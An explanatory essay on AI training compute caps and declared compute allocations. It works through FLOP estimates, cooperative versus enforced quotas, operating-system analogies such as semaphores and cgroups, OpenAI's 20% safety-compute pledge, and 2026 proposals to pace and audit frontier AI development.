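# Cooperative and enforced compute caps on AI training: what happens when a developer ignores its declared allocation

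## Compute, caps and declared allocations

A compute cap limits the computing work or hardware that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer may use. "Compute" means both the work that chips do and their capacity to do it. Researchers have proposed such caps, and legislators have adopted milder measures, because training the most capable AI models takes enormous amounts of computing and because chips are easier to find and count than ideas or data. Many of these schemes rely on a declared allocation, in which a developer states how much compute it will use, or how it will divide its compute among different purposes, and everyone else trusts it to keep to that statement. A counting semaphore in programming works in a similar way. It is a shared counter that keeps the number of users of a resource under a limit, provided that every program checks it first.

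### What a training run is

A modern AI model is a neural network, which combines an input with a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. For a language model, the developer feeds in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), the network predicts the next token, and an algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A training run repeats this over trillions of tokens on thousands of linked chips. Runs for leading models usually last two to four months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre.

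Inference is running a trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a handful can run a single copy afterwards. This difference explains much of the interest in capping training, because a regulator would have a few very large sites to watch, whereas a limit on inference would have to cover small clusters everywhere.

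Nearly all the work in a training run is multiplying and adding numbers, so a run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. This total is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Erben and colleagues describe some practical advantages of basing rules on the total. A developer can estimate it before the run begins, an outsider can check it from hardware use without seeing the model's design, and it rises with both the model's general ability and the money spent.

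### Two estimates and a worked example

There are two standard ways to arrive at the total. One starts from the model. Passing a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice that. Together they make six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

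Some networks use only part of themselves for any given token, and for those the formula takes the active parameters alone.

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. For Nvidia's H100, the field's usual yardstick, it is close to 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60%. *Estimation*, a method page from the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, gives 30% to 50% for large runs.

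An estimate of training compute based on model size and data can be checked against the number and speed of the chips used. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports training a model of 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the paper's figure. The paper also reports using up to 16,384 H100s, each running at about 400 trillion operations per second, or roughly 41% of peak. At that rate, the full set of chips would take about 67 days to reach the same total, which is a plausible length for such a run.

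The two methods do not always agree this closely. Across 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to try both, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A run that one method puts at 0.9 × 10^25 could therefore come out near 1.3 × 10^25 by the other, which would put it over a limit of 10^25. They propose requiring both figures and taking the geometric mean. The difference matters little when limits are a factor of ten apart, but a developer who wants to stay just under a limit has some room to choose the method that gives the lower figure.

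The reference case here is a cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the cluster does 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a day. The table shows how long this cluster and one ten times the size take to reach three totals. It assumes 40% utilisation for both, which is a little generous for the larger one. A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour.

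| Training total | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | about 3 days | about 7 hours | 0.7 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 29 days | about 3 days | 7 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | about 290 days | about 29 days | 69 million |

Clusters of 100,000 chips have existed since 2024. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the 10,000-chip cluster four years. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows roughly fivefold a year, so a limit set at the frontier when it is drafted will be well below the frontier by the time it takes effect.

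### Why compute, and what wears a cap down

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for governing AI through compute. AI needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can easily copy data and algorithms, and nobody can take them back once they are released. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, and the computation they perform can be measured. A large training run is also hard to hide, because it needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power.

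Production and ownership of AI chips are also concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

FLOP are an imperfect proxy for the dangerous capability people want to limit, because the compute needed to reach any given capability keeps falling as developers find better algorithms and data. The rate is poorly known. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Anson Ho, in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, guesses a factor of about 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and concedes that the evidence is poor.

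If the compute needed to train a given model falls by a factor of 10 each year, a model that now takes 29 days to train on the 10,000-chip cluster would take 3 days next year. At a factor of 3 a year, the same reduction would take about two years, and at a factor of 60 it would take seven months. A regulator who wants to keep catching the same capability has to keep lowering the cap, as Barnett points out, and eventually the necessary cluster becomes too small for anyone to monitor.

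A compute cap on its own seems unlikely to do much to slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it, even though researchers need compute for their experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used in the original papers' experiments for 36 innovations behind two families of openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. A cap as low as the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of these innovations, as would a cap of eight H100s. The published experiments leave out failed attempts, so the researchers used more compute than these estimates show, but under a cap they would also have used it more sparingly.

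### Four limits that go by similar names

Suppose the developer with 10,000 chips trains one model for 40 days and uses 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether it has broken a limit depends on which of four kinds of limit applies.

If the rule caps a run's total compute at 10^25 FLOP, the developer broke it on day 29. The proposed US–China treaty also caps each run's total, at 10^24. A cap on single runs doesn't limit how many runs a developer may do. Barnett discusses a variant that closes this gap by giving each developer a budget for all its operations, for instance 10^21 FLOP a month, which resets at intervals or after an audit.

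Under a cap of 10,000 chips in use at once, the developer has complied and may continue for as long as it likes. This limit most resembles a semaphore, since it counts units as they are taken and returned. It restrains total compute only by slowing large runs. Barnett's example of a strict hardware cap would allow five H100s, which would need about 16 years at 40% utilisation to reach 10^24 FLOP.

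Crossing a compute threshold triggers duties, such as notifying an authority or testing the model for dangerous abilities, but training may continue. The developer took on these duties on day 29. It breaks the rule only if it fails to carry them out, regardless of how much more compute it uses. The European Union's line at 10^25 FLOP is a threshold, though people often call it a cap.

The remaining kind is an allocation, which divides a company's compute among uses such as training, serving customers and safety research. The 40-day run does not show whether the developer has kept to one. An allocation stated as a share also does not limit how much compute goes to each use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and that research and inference each took roughly half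 of it in 2025. A company that held its research share fixed through similar growth would have kept to its allocation while using about 17 times as much compute for research.

### Cooperative and enforced quotas

Any of these limits can be cooperative or enforced. A cooperative limit binds only developers who follow its procedure. The developer counts its own FLOP, compares the count with the limit and stops on reaching it. If it skips the comparison, the chips keep running. Under an enforced limit, a separate party or mechanism cuts off the compute whether or not the developer tries to comply. For example, a cloud company might close the account, or a circuit might halt the chip when its permitted operations run out.

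Whether a quota is cooperative is a separate matter from whether it is voluntary. A law with heavy fines still sets a cooperative quota in this sense if only the developer's decision to obey stops the run. Fines can make obedience much more likely, and they may well be enough for a company with a reputation and assets to lose. However, they apply only after a violation has happened and been discovered.

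The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would check for the notification before granting access to large amounts of compute. The scheme would be cooperative if it relied on notification alone, but the provider's check makes it an enforced quota, at least for developers who rent from a participating provider.

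Four questions bring out where a given arrangement stands, and what happens in it when one developer ignores its allocation.

Whoever physically controls the chips can switch them off, and that is often not the developer. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips, so no outside provider can deny them access.

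The developer, the data center's owner, a device attached to the chip or an inspector may count the compute used. Outsiders can roughly check a count based on chips and hours, while one based on parameters and tokens depends on details that companies treat as secret. However, Erben and colleagues note that the hardware count covers all the work done on the chips and cannot separate one use from another. An outside count could therefore support a cap on chips fairly well but be of little help in checking an allocation, because the developer itself labels the work as research or inference.

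Under an enforced quota, a job without permission fails to start or is stopped. Under a cooperative quota, the job runs but its compute use is not added to the count, so the other parties go on believing that there is room under the limit.

A cap that counts only the final training run usually misses a good deal of a developer's compute use. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. The final runs came to about 10% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at another, MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generated training data and unreleased models. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs' share of FLOP may be somewhat higher than their share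 of spending. Even the five best-resourced developers together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate.

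## Counting semaphores and kernel limits on a single computer

Programmers had to deal with ignored allocations long before anyone proposed capping AI training. Programs running at the same time on one computer share its memory, processors and files, and their total use can't exceed what the machine can supply. Edsger Dijkstra's *Co-operating sequential processes* (1968) described two schemes for sharing resources that textbooks still teach. The semaphore relies on every program to request the resource before using it. The banker's algorithm puts the resource under a central allocator, which grants it a little at a time. Modern operating systems go further and track what each program uses, whether or not it made a request. On a single computer, one can follow each scheme step by step and see exactly what a program gains by ignoring the rules.

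### Acquire and release

Suppose a computer has several tape drives and keeps the number of free ones in its memory. A program that wants a drive reads the number, finds a 1, replaces it with a 0 and takes the drive. If a second program reads the 1 before it is replaced, both use the same drive. This can happen because, as Dijkstra explains, reading a number leaves no trace for other programs to react to. Additions to a shared number can be lost in the same way. If two programs each try to raise a 6 by one, both may read the 6 and write 7, leaving the number at 7 instead of 8.

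A semaphore is a non-negative integer that programs can access only through two operations. Dijkstra called them P and V, after Dutch words, and programmers now often call them acquire and release.

An acquire lowers the counter by one if it is above zero, and the program continues. If the counter is at zero, the program waits. A release raises the counter by one. If several programs are waiting, one completes its acquire and the others keep waiting; Dijkstra's definition does not specify which one. Both operations are indivisible, so no other program can access the counter while one is in progress, which prevents both of the accidents above.

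A semaphore that takes only the values 0 and 1 admits one program at a time. Dijkstra credits the physicist and computer designer C. S. Scholten with showing how useful larger values can be. A semaphore that starts at N, called a counting semaphore, admits up to N programs at a time.

The rule that programs may reach the semaphore only through P and V protects the counter but not the tape drives. The programming language Java has a counting semaphore that hands out "permits", but the Java documentation's *Class Semaphore* page explains that these are not objects. The semaphore "just keeps a count" of how many are available. A program that has acquired a unit therefore has no token to present, and the drive works equally well for a program that has not acquired one.

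### Four users under a limit of three

Take a semaphore that starts at 3 and five programs, A to E, each of which wants one unit of the resource.

| Event | Counter afterwards | Programs using the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | none |
| A acquires | 2 | A |
| B acquires | 1 | A, B |
| C acquires | 0 | A, B, C |
| D asks and has to wait | 0 | A, B, C |
| E skips the request and starts | 0 | A, B, C, E |
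| A releases, which lets D in | 0 | B, C, D, E |
| E stops | 0 | B, C, D |

The counter is correct on every line, but the limit is still broken. When E starts, the counter stands at 0 because three units are out. E ignores the procedure and runs anyway, while D is still waiting for a unit, and the counter's history never records E. The excess remains after A leaves, because D immediately takes A's place and use stays at four.

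Other mistakes make the counter wrong. A program may acquire a unit and never release it, perhaps because it crashed or the programmer forgot the release call. With a starting value of 3, one lost unit leaves room for two users, and after three losses every later program waits forever. This wastes the resource but never pushes use over the limit. A program that holds a unit it no longer needs also wastes the resource, but only until it releases the unit.

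Releasing a unit that one never acquired is worse. By Dijkstra's definition, V adds one to the counter without checking that the same program performed a P earlier. A stray release while the semaphore stands at 3 takes it to 4, and four programs can then acquire properly and run together. An inspector would find nothing wrong with any of the four. In the trace above, if E had performed a release on stopping, the counter would have gone to 1 with B, C and D still running, and a fourth program could have entered with a valid acquire.

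The semaphore's guarantee can now be put exactly. Let N be the starting value and S the current value of the counter. The number of units out, according to the counter, is N − S, and since an acquire never takes S below zero, this is at most N. Each unit of real use either has one of these recorded units standing against it or has none. Call the use that has none U, for uncounted. Then

real use ≤ N + U

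In the trace, U is 1 while E runs. After a stray release, U is 1 again once four programs are sharing three recorded units. If a program crashes without releasing its unit, the unit stays recorded although no program is using it, so real use falls below the bound.

The semaphore holds declared use to N but has no effect on undeclared use, U. Suppose a cap allows 10,000 chips in use at once, and a developer runs its declared 10,000 plus another 15,000 in secret. Its declaration is accurate for the chips it covers, but real use is 25,000. The cap's effect in practice therefore depends on what limits U. Someone else's possession of the chips, an inspection, or the fear of a fine might limit it, or it might not be limited at all.

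On a single computer, use that the semaphore doesn't count often causes a visible malfunction. Programmers tend to set the semaphore's count, N, to the number of units that exist, so an extra program interferes with another, for instance when both write to the same tape and produce garbage. A compute cap, by contrast, is set below what the available chips can do. An undeclared training run on spare chips doesn't disturb anyone else's work, so no malfunction will reveal it.

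### Locks that a program may ignore

File locks are cooperative in the same way. On Linux, a program can call the function flock to lock a file before working on it. Several programs can hold a shared lock on one file, which suits reading, but only one can hold an exclusive lock, which suits writing. A program that requests a lock incompatible with an existing one normally waits, as it would at a semaphore. But these locks are only advisory. According to the Linux manual's *flock(2)* page, a process (a running program) with suitable permissions on the file "is free to ignore the use of flock()" and read or write anyway.

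The designers of System V, a version of the Unix operating system, had tried to do better with mandatory locks, which the kernel enforced. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs have to go through it to open files, obtain memory or start other programs. If one program held a read lock on a file, the kernel blocked all others from writing to it, and a write lock blocked them from reading it too. Linux copied the scheme in the 1990s. An old guide to the feature explained that ideally every program would honour advisory locks, but that a lot of code was poorly written.

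Linux no longer has mandatory locks. The kernel developer Jeff Layton (2021) deleted them, along with the guide, in the patch *fs: remove mandatory file locking support*, and his patch to the manual page *fcntl.2* (2021) dates the end of support to Linux 5.15. Layton says he removed the feature because hardly anyone used it. The kernel's developers had made it optional in 2015, and Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, two widely used versions of Linux, soon switched it off, as did several others later. The only problem Layton had heard of in that time was a computer that failed to restart properly because an old settings file still asked for mandatory locking, which the owner did not use.

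The deleted guide gives another reason: the locks were unreliable. When a program wrote to a file, the kernel checked for a mandatory lock only once, at the start of the operation. Another program could obtain a lock after that check but before the data changed, so the file would change despite a lock meant to prevent it. Reading had a similar flaw. The guide also warned that even the administrator could not override a mandatory lock, so a faulty program that locked a crucial file could do a lot of damage.

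Both problems could recur with compute. If a regulator checks a developer's declaration only before training begins, the run can grow afterwards, which is the same gap between check and use that made these locks unreliable. The low uptake is a warning too. Mandatory locking was off by default, and locks stayed advisory unless an administrator enabled it on a disk and then marked each file.

Whether a lock binds can also depend on where the file is. Up to Linux 5.4, a flock lock on a file shared through SMB, a network file-sharing protocol, applied only on the computer that placed it, and the file appeared unlocked to users on other machines. Since Linux 5.5, the system has translated the lock into one of SMB's own, which are mandatory, so attempts to read or write the locked file from elsewhere fail. The program makes the same call in both cases, but the lock now binds other machines because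 the request reaches the server that shares the file.

### The banker who keeps the money

A semaphore can leave programs stuck even when all of them follow the rules, if each needs several units to finish. In Dijkstra's example, two programs share a computer with 100 pages of storage. One holds 40 pages and may need up to 80, and the other holds 20 and may need up to 60, which leaves 40 free. If each program takes one more page, 38 are free, but each may still need 39 before it can finish and give anything back. They could then wait for each other indefinitely, unless someone kills one of them. Dijkstra called this the deadly embrace, and programmers now call it deadlock.

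One safe remedy is to admit programs only while their combined maximum needs do not exceed the total supply. Dijkstra thought this too restrictive, since programs seldom need their maximum the whole time they run. Here the two maximums total 140, so one program would have to wait for the other to finish even though there is usually room for both.

His alternative is a banker with a fixed capital in florins, the Dutch currency of the time. Each customer states in advance the most it will ever need, and the banker accepts anyone whose stated need does not exceed his capital. The customer may then borrow and repay one florin at a time, provided its loan never exceeds its stated need. When a customer asks for another florin, the banker works out what would happen if he paid:

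1. He subtracts all loans from his capital to find his cash, and subtracts each customer's loan from its stated need to find what it may still claim.
2. He looks for a customer whose whole remaining claim he could pay from cash.
3. He supposes that this customer finishes and repays its entire loan, adds the loan to his cash, and looks for the next customer he could satisfy.
4. If he can get through all the customers in this way, the position is safe and he pays the florin. Otherwise the customer has to wait.

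Suppose the banker has 10 florins and three customers, whose stated needs add up to 20.

| Customer | Stated need | Loan | Further claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Loans total 7, so he has 3 in cash. The position is safe. He could pay B's remaining 3, and B's repayment would leave him with 5. That would cover A's claim of 4. A's repayment would then bring him to 8, which is enough to cover C's claim of 6.

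Now A asks for one more florin. Paying it would leave the banker with 2 in cash against claims of 3, 3 and 6, none of which he could meet, so A has to wait. If B asks instead, paying would also leave 2 in cash, but B's claim would fall to 2. The banker could then lend B enough to finish, then A, then C, so he pays. He has the same cash in both cases, and the different answers come entirely from the customers' declarations.

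A customer gains little from a false declaration. Suppose B needs 7 florins but declares 5 to look like an easy customer. The banker lends up to 5 and then stops. Skipping the request worked for program E, but it gains B nothing because the sixth florin is in the banker's safe. Uncounted use is zero here because the banker holds the florins until he lends them.

The banker can enforce the ceiling because he holds the cash, but he can't enforce repayment. Dijkstra assumes that every customer finishes in a finite time and returns the whole loan. If B gets stuck at 5 florins and keeps them while A holds 3 and C holds 2, the banker has nothing left to lend, and A and C may wait forever. B's false statement has then hurt customers who told the truth, although total lending never exceeded 10 florins.

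Dijkstra also applies the banker's algorithm to magnetic tape drives, with each florin standing for permission to use one drive. The banker then holds the permissions, but someone else may hold the drives. Withholding permission works as well as withholding money only if a drive will not run without permission.

A declared allocation under a compute cap corresponds to the customer's stated need in the banker's algorithm. A cloud provider that rents out chips could act as the banker, since it can refuse to supply more. A developer that owns its chips is more like a customer who already holds the bank's capital, because it has the chips and only reports its use from time to time.

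### Limits that the kernel applies

An operating system's kernel is in a similar position to the banker because it allocates memory and processor time, which a program on that computer cannot get anywhere else. Linux limits the use of both through control groups, or cgroups, which Heo (2015) documents in *Control Group v2*. An administrator sorts the running processes into a tree of groups and sets limits on each group. A new process starts in the same group as the process that created it, so a program does not get a fresh allowance by copying itself.

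What happens at the limit depends on the resource:

| Setting | What it limits | What the kernel does at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| pids.max | number of processes in the group | refuses to create another |
| cpu.max | processor time in each period | holds the group back until the next period |
| memory.high | memory, as a softer limit | slows the group down and tries to recover memory |
| memory.max | memory, as a hard limit | tries to recover memory, then kills a process |

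Suppose an administrator sets pids.max to 3 for a control group that already contains three processes. If one of them tries to start a fourth, the kernel returns an error and does not create the process. Program E could use a resource without asking the semaphore for a unit because those are separate actions. The same trick fails here because the request that creates a process is the event the kernel counts.

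The kernel also tracks when memory is released. It charges memory to the group that first used it and keeps the charge until the memory is freed. A program cannot cancel the charge by announcing a release while it keeps using the memory. When a program crashes, the kernel takes back its memory.

An administrator can let an ordinary user manage part of the tree. That user may create subgroups and divide the allowance among them but, as Heo writes, "nothing can escape the resource restrictions imposed by the parent". The user also cannot move processes between that part and the rest of the tree, because doing so requires permission at a point above both.

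So U is close to, but not exactly, zero for processes inside a group. Heo describes the memory tracking as "not completely water-tight". It covers all the major kinds of use, but one kind, huge pages, counts towards a group's total only if the administrator enables this. When several groups use the same memory, the kernel charges it to one of them, and which one is unpredictable. Usage can exceed the memory.high limit under extreme conditions, and can even exceed memory.max temporarily.

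The limit on processor time does not account for how fast the processor is running, so two groups with equal allowances can get different amounts of work done. A compute cap written in chip-hours would have the same weakness, because a developer with faster chips or better utilisation gets more FLOP out of each chip-hour.

Control groups can also divide processor time by weight. Each active group gets a share in proportion to its weight, and one group can use all the processor time if the others are idle. An allocation stated as a share of an AI company's compute works like a weight.

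### Anderson's three conditions

Semaphores and advisory locks work well enough when programmers mean to cooperate. The US Air Force had a harder problem in the early 1970s because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some of them would attack the system from within. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel of specialists that the commercial systems of the day could not withstand such attacks. Their designers had expected a friendly environment and built the controls to contain accidents.

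The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three conditions for it:

- It must always be invoked. If the check does not apply to some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the remaining conditions themselves.
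- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worth nothing.
- It must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely. Otherwise nobody can know whether it works in every case.

Anderson applied these conditions to a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. Under the first condition, all of GCOS III therefore counted as part of the security mechanism. It had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

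A semaphore is easily small enough to verify, and programs can change its counter only through P and V, but it fails the first condition because a program can use the resource without invoking it. Linux's mandatory locks also failed this condition, because the kernel checked only at the start of an operation. Control groups come close to meeting it for the resources they cover, but they are much harder to verify because they are part of the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code and has never been verified in full.

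Anderson also had little faith in testing systems by attacking them. Such attacks had always succeeded up to then, but he pointed out that a failed one would have shown only that the state of the system was unknown. The same caution applies to a compute cap that nobody has yet been caught violating. He also doubted that a system could be made secure later if its designers had not planned for it, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to add limits to chips already in use.

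Even a perfect mechanism of this kind does not constrain some people and machines. Anderson's concept assumes that the system identifies its users correctly and that guards or locked doors protect the equipment. It also assumes that those who build and maintain the system are trustworthy, because one of them could leave a hidden way in. On a Linux machine, the administrator sets the limits and can change them, and the group at the root of the tree is exempt. An administrator can also move processes into a group that is already full, or set a group's limit below the number of processes it contains. In both cases the existing processes keep running and the kernel refuses only new ones.

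A kernel also doesn't count use on other computers, so a user with accounts on two machines has two allowances. Under the first machine's limit, use on the second is part of U.

A large AI developer normally administers its own cluster, even when it rents the chips. It can set limits on its research teams that may bind every engineer, but it can also raise those limits whenever it wants a larger run. The quota is therefore enforced against the staff but cooperative towards a regulator, who has only the company's promise not to change the setting. It would be enforced against the company only if another party controlled the setting and the limit also covered the company's other clusters.

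### How far the analogy goes

A process returns a semaphore's units when it finishes with them, just as a developer releases chips under a cap on the number in use at once. FLOP can't be reused, so a cap on a training run's total compute resembles a budget that starts at, say, 10^25 FLOP and only goes down.

Of the kernel limits, cpu.max is the most like a budget, because it gives a group of processes a new allowance of CPU time in every period. Barnett's monthly budget of 10^21 FLOP has the same form. His limit would be severe, since the 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would use up the month's allowance in about four minutes.

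This difference makes late enforcement much less useful for a compute budget than for a memory limit. If the kernel kills a process that has taken too much memory, the memory is free again at once and the breach is over. If an authority stops the 10,000-chip cluster on day 40, the run will have passed its cap of 10^25 FLOP 11 days earlier. Developers save copies of a model's parameters at intervals during training, so the company would still have a model trained well past the limit. Somebody would also have to make the company delete that model or lock it away.

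A developer that ignores its compute allocation is also harder to find than a program that ignores a semaphore. Program E was missing from the semaphore's count but appeared in the operating system's list of running processes, so an administrator who compared the two would have found it in seconds. No such list exists for the world's training runs. Someone has to build a substitute from sales records, electricity use, inspections or reports from the chips, and each of these can miss some runs.

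In other respects companies are easier to control than programs. No fine will make a program request a lock that its author forgot about. A company can weigh what it would gain by exceeding its allocation against what it would lose if caught. Put simply, exceeding the limit is a bad bet when

probability of detection × penalty > gain from exceeding the limit

If the extra training were worth $1 billion to a company and the chance of detection were 20%, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion to deter it. That sum includes lost customers and damage to the company's reputation as well as fines. A cooperative quota can therefore keep U small among companies even though no mechanism stops the chips, whereas a semaphore cannot do the same with programs.

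Deterrence still requires somebody to look for uncounted use, because the penalty needed depends on the probability of detection. If that probability were 2% instead of 20%, the penalty would have to exceed $50 billion, more than most companies could pay. Deterrence also works less well on a company that expects to be bankrupt or far ahead of its rivals by the time anyone finds out.

Companies also react to each other's behavior, whereas Program D keeps waiting at the semaphore however many other programs go ahead of it. A developer that suspects a competitor of training beyond its allocation has a reason to do the same, and may do so even if the competitor has kept to the limit. Uncounted use by one company could therefore lead to more by others.

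## Company compute pledges and the proposal to audit them

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to research on keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. The work went to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The pledge set a minimum for one use of compute, not a cap, but it still tests how reliable a declared allocation is when nobody outside the company can check it.

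OpenAI's phrase "secured to date" tied the promise to the compute that the company had or could count on in mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Taking the end of 2023 as a rough base, a fifth of the original stock would be about 1% of the company's capacity two years later. OpenAI did not specify whether the team would have a fifth of those chips for the whole four years or a fixed total of compute to use over that time. It also did not say how it would count the compute or when it would report on it.

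Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute, but he gave no figures. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month that the team's compute never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. He cited about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team. TechCrunch had published a similar account a few days earlier from one person on the team, who may also have been among Fortune's sources.

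OpenAI gave its fullest answer that summer, after five US senators asked whether it would honour the pledge. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that the company had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was keeping the pledge. Sam Altman, the chief executive, repeated this in public, but neither man gave figures. Their interpretation fits poorly with the 2023 announcement, which described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing efforts on the safety of models like ChatGPT.

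If the 20% was meant for the team, the reporting suggests that OpenAI broke its promise. If it covered everything the company counts as safety work, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI kept its promise. Either way, the allocation constrained the team, which could not simply take the chips it wanted, but it did not constrain the leaders who handed them out.

### The turn to pacing

In 2026 the debate moved from reserving compute for safety to slowing other AI development. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. According to *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published the following week, they asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. The AI Futures Project is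 a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies bring in outside evaluators with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. He also outlines legislation that would add risk assessments, mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

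In the second essay, published on November 30, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

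Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think it will make very little difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and adds that the group's model probably underestimates the delay slightly. Anthropic delayed one run but did not stop its research. According to Denain and Wu, final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024, which makes the low estimate easier to believe. If Anthropic's spending is roughly similar, most of its research compute stayed in use.

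Lifland expects more from the waiting period. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests that a law might start with 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and they come from people who want a much longer slowdown than Amodei does.

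A waiting period restricts which models a company may use for research, while a cap restricts how much compute the research gets. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that the cap is similarly good or slightly better, and that having both would be ideal, politics aside. The cap slows research immediately, but the waiting period has more effect in the long run.

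President Trump took the opposite course when he hosted the major AI companies at the White House on September 29. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms Trump offered them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Even supporters of pacing had not agreed on what it meant in practice. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that favouring pacing was very easy, but defending any particular mechanism for it was much harder. He warned that unless somebody worked out the mechanisms and their enforcement now, policymakers would turn to a flawed version later.

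### Logging and publishing the allocation

The day before, Dean and Larsen (2026) had published a concrete mechanism in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. AI companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. The companies would then move compute away from capabilities research and development (R&D), the work that makes AI more capable. The disclosure takes four steps.

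The company first logs every workload on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. An entry for a research job also identifies the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs and agents that the job started. This lets a reader of the log follow a chain of work that no person launched directly. For customer use, the log gives the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds back into training. It also includes the transcript, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement.

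In the second step, the company turns the log into shares. Because it owns or rents several kinds of chip, it converts their hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. The conversion rate can change the result substantially. Suppose a company serves customers on 100,000 H100s and does its research on 40,000 newer chips, each doing the work of 2.5 H100s. Research takes half of its compute. If the company counts each newer chip as only 2 H100s, research appears to take 44%. A newer chip's advantage varies with the kind of work, so an honest company might arrive at either figure. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion rates.

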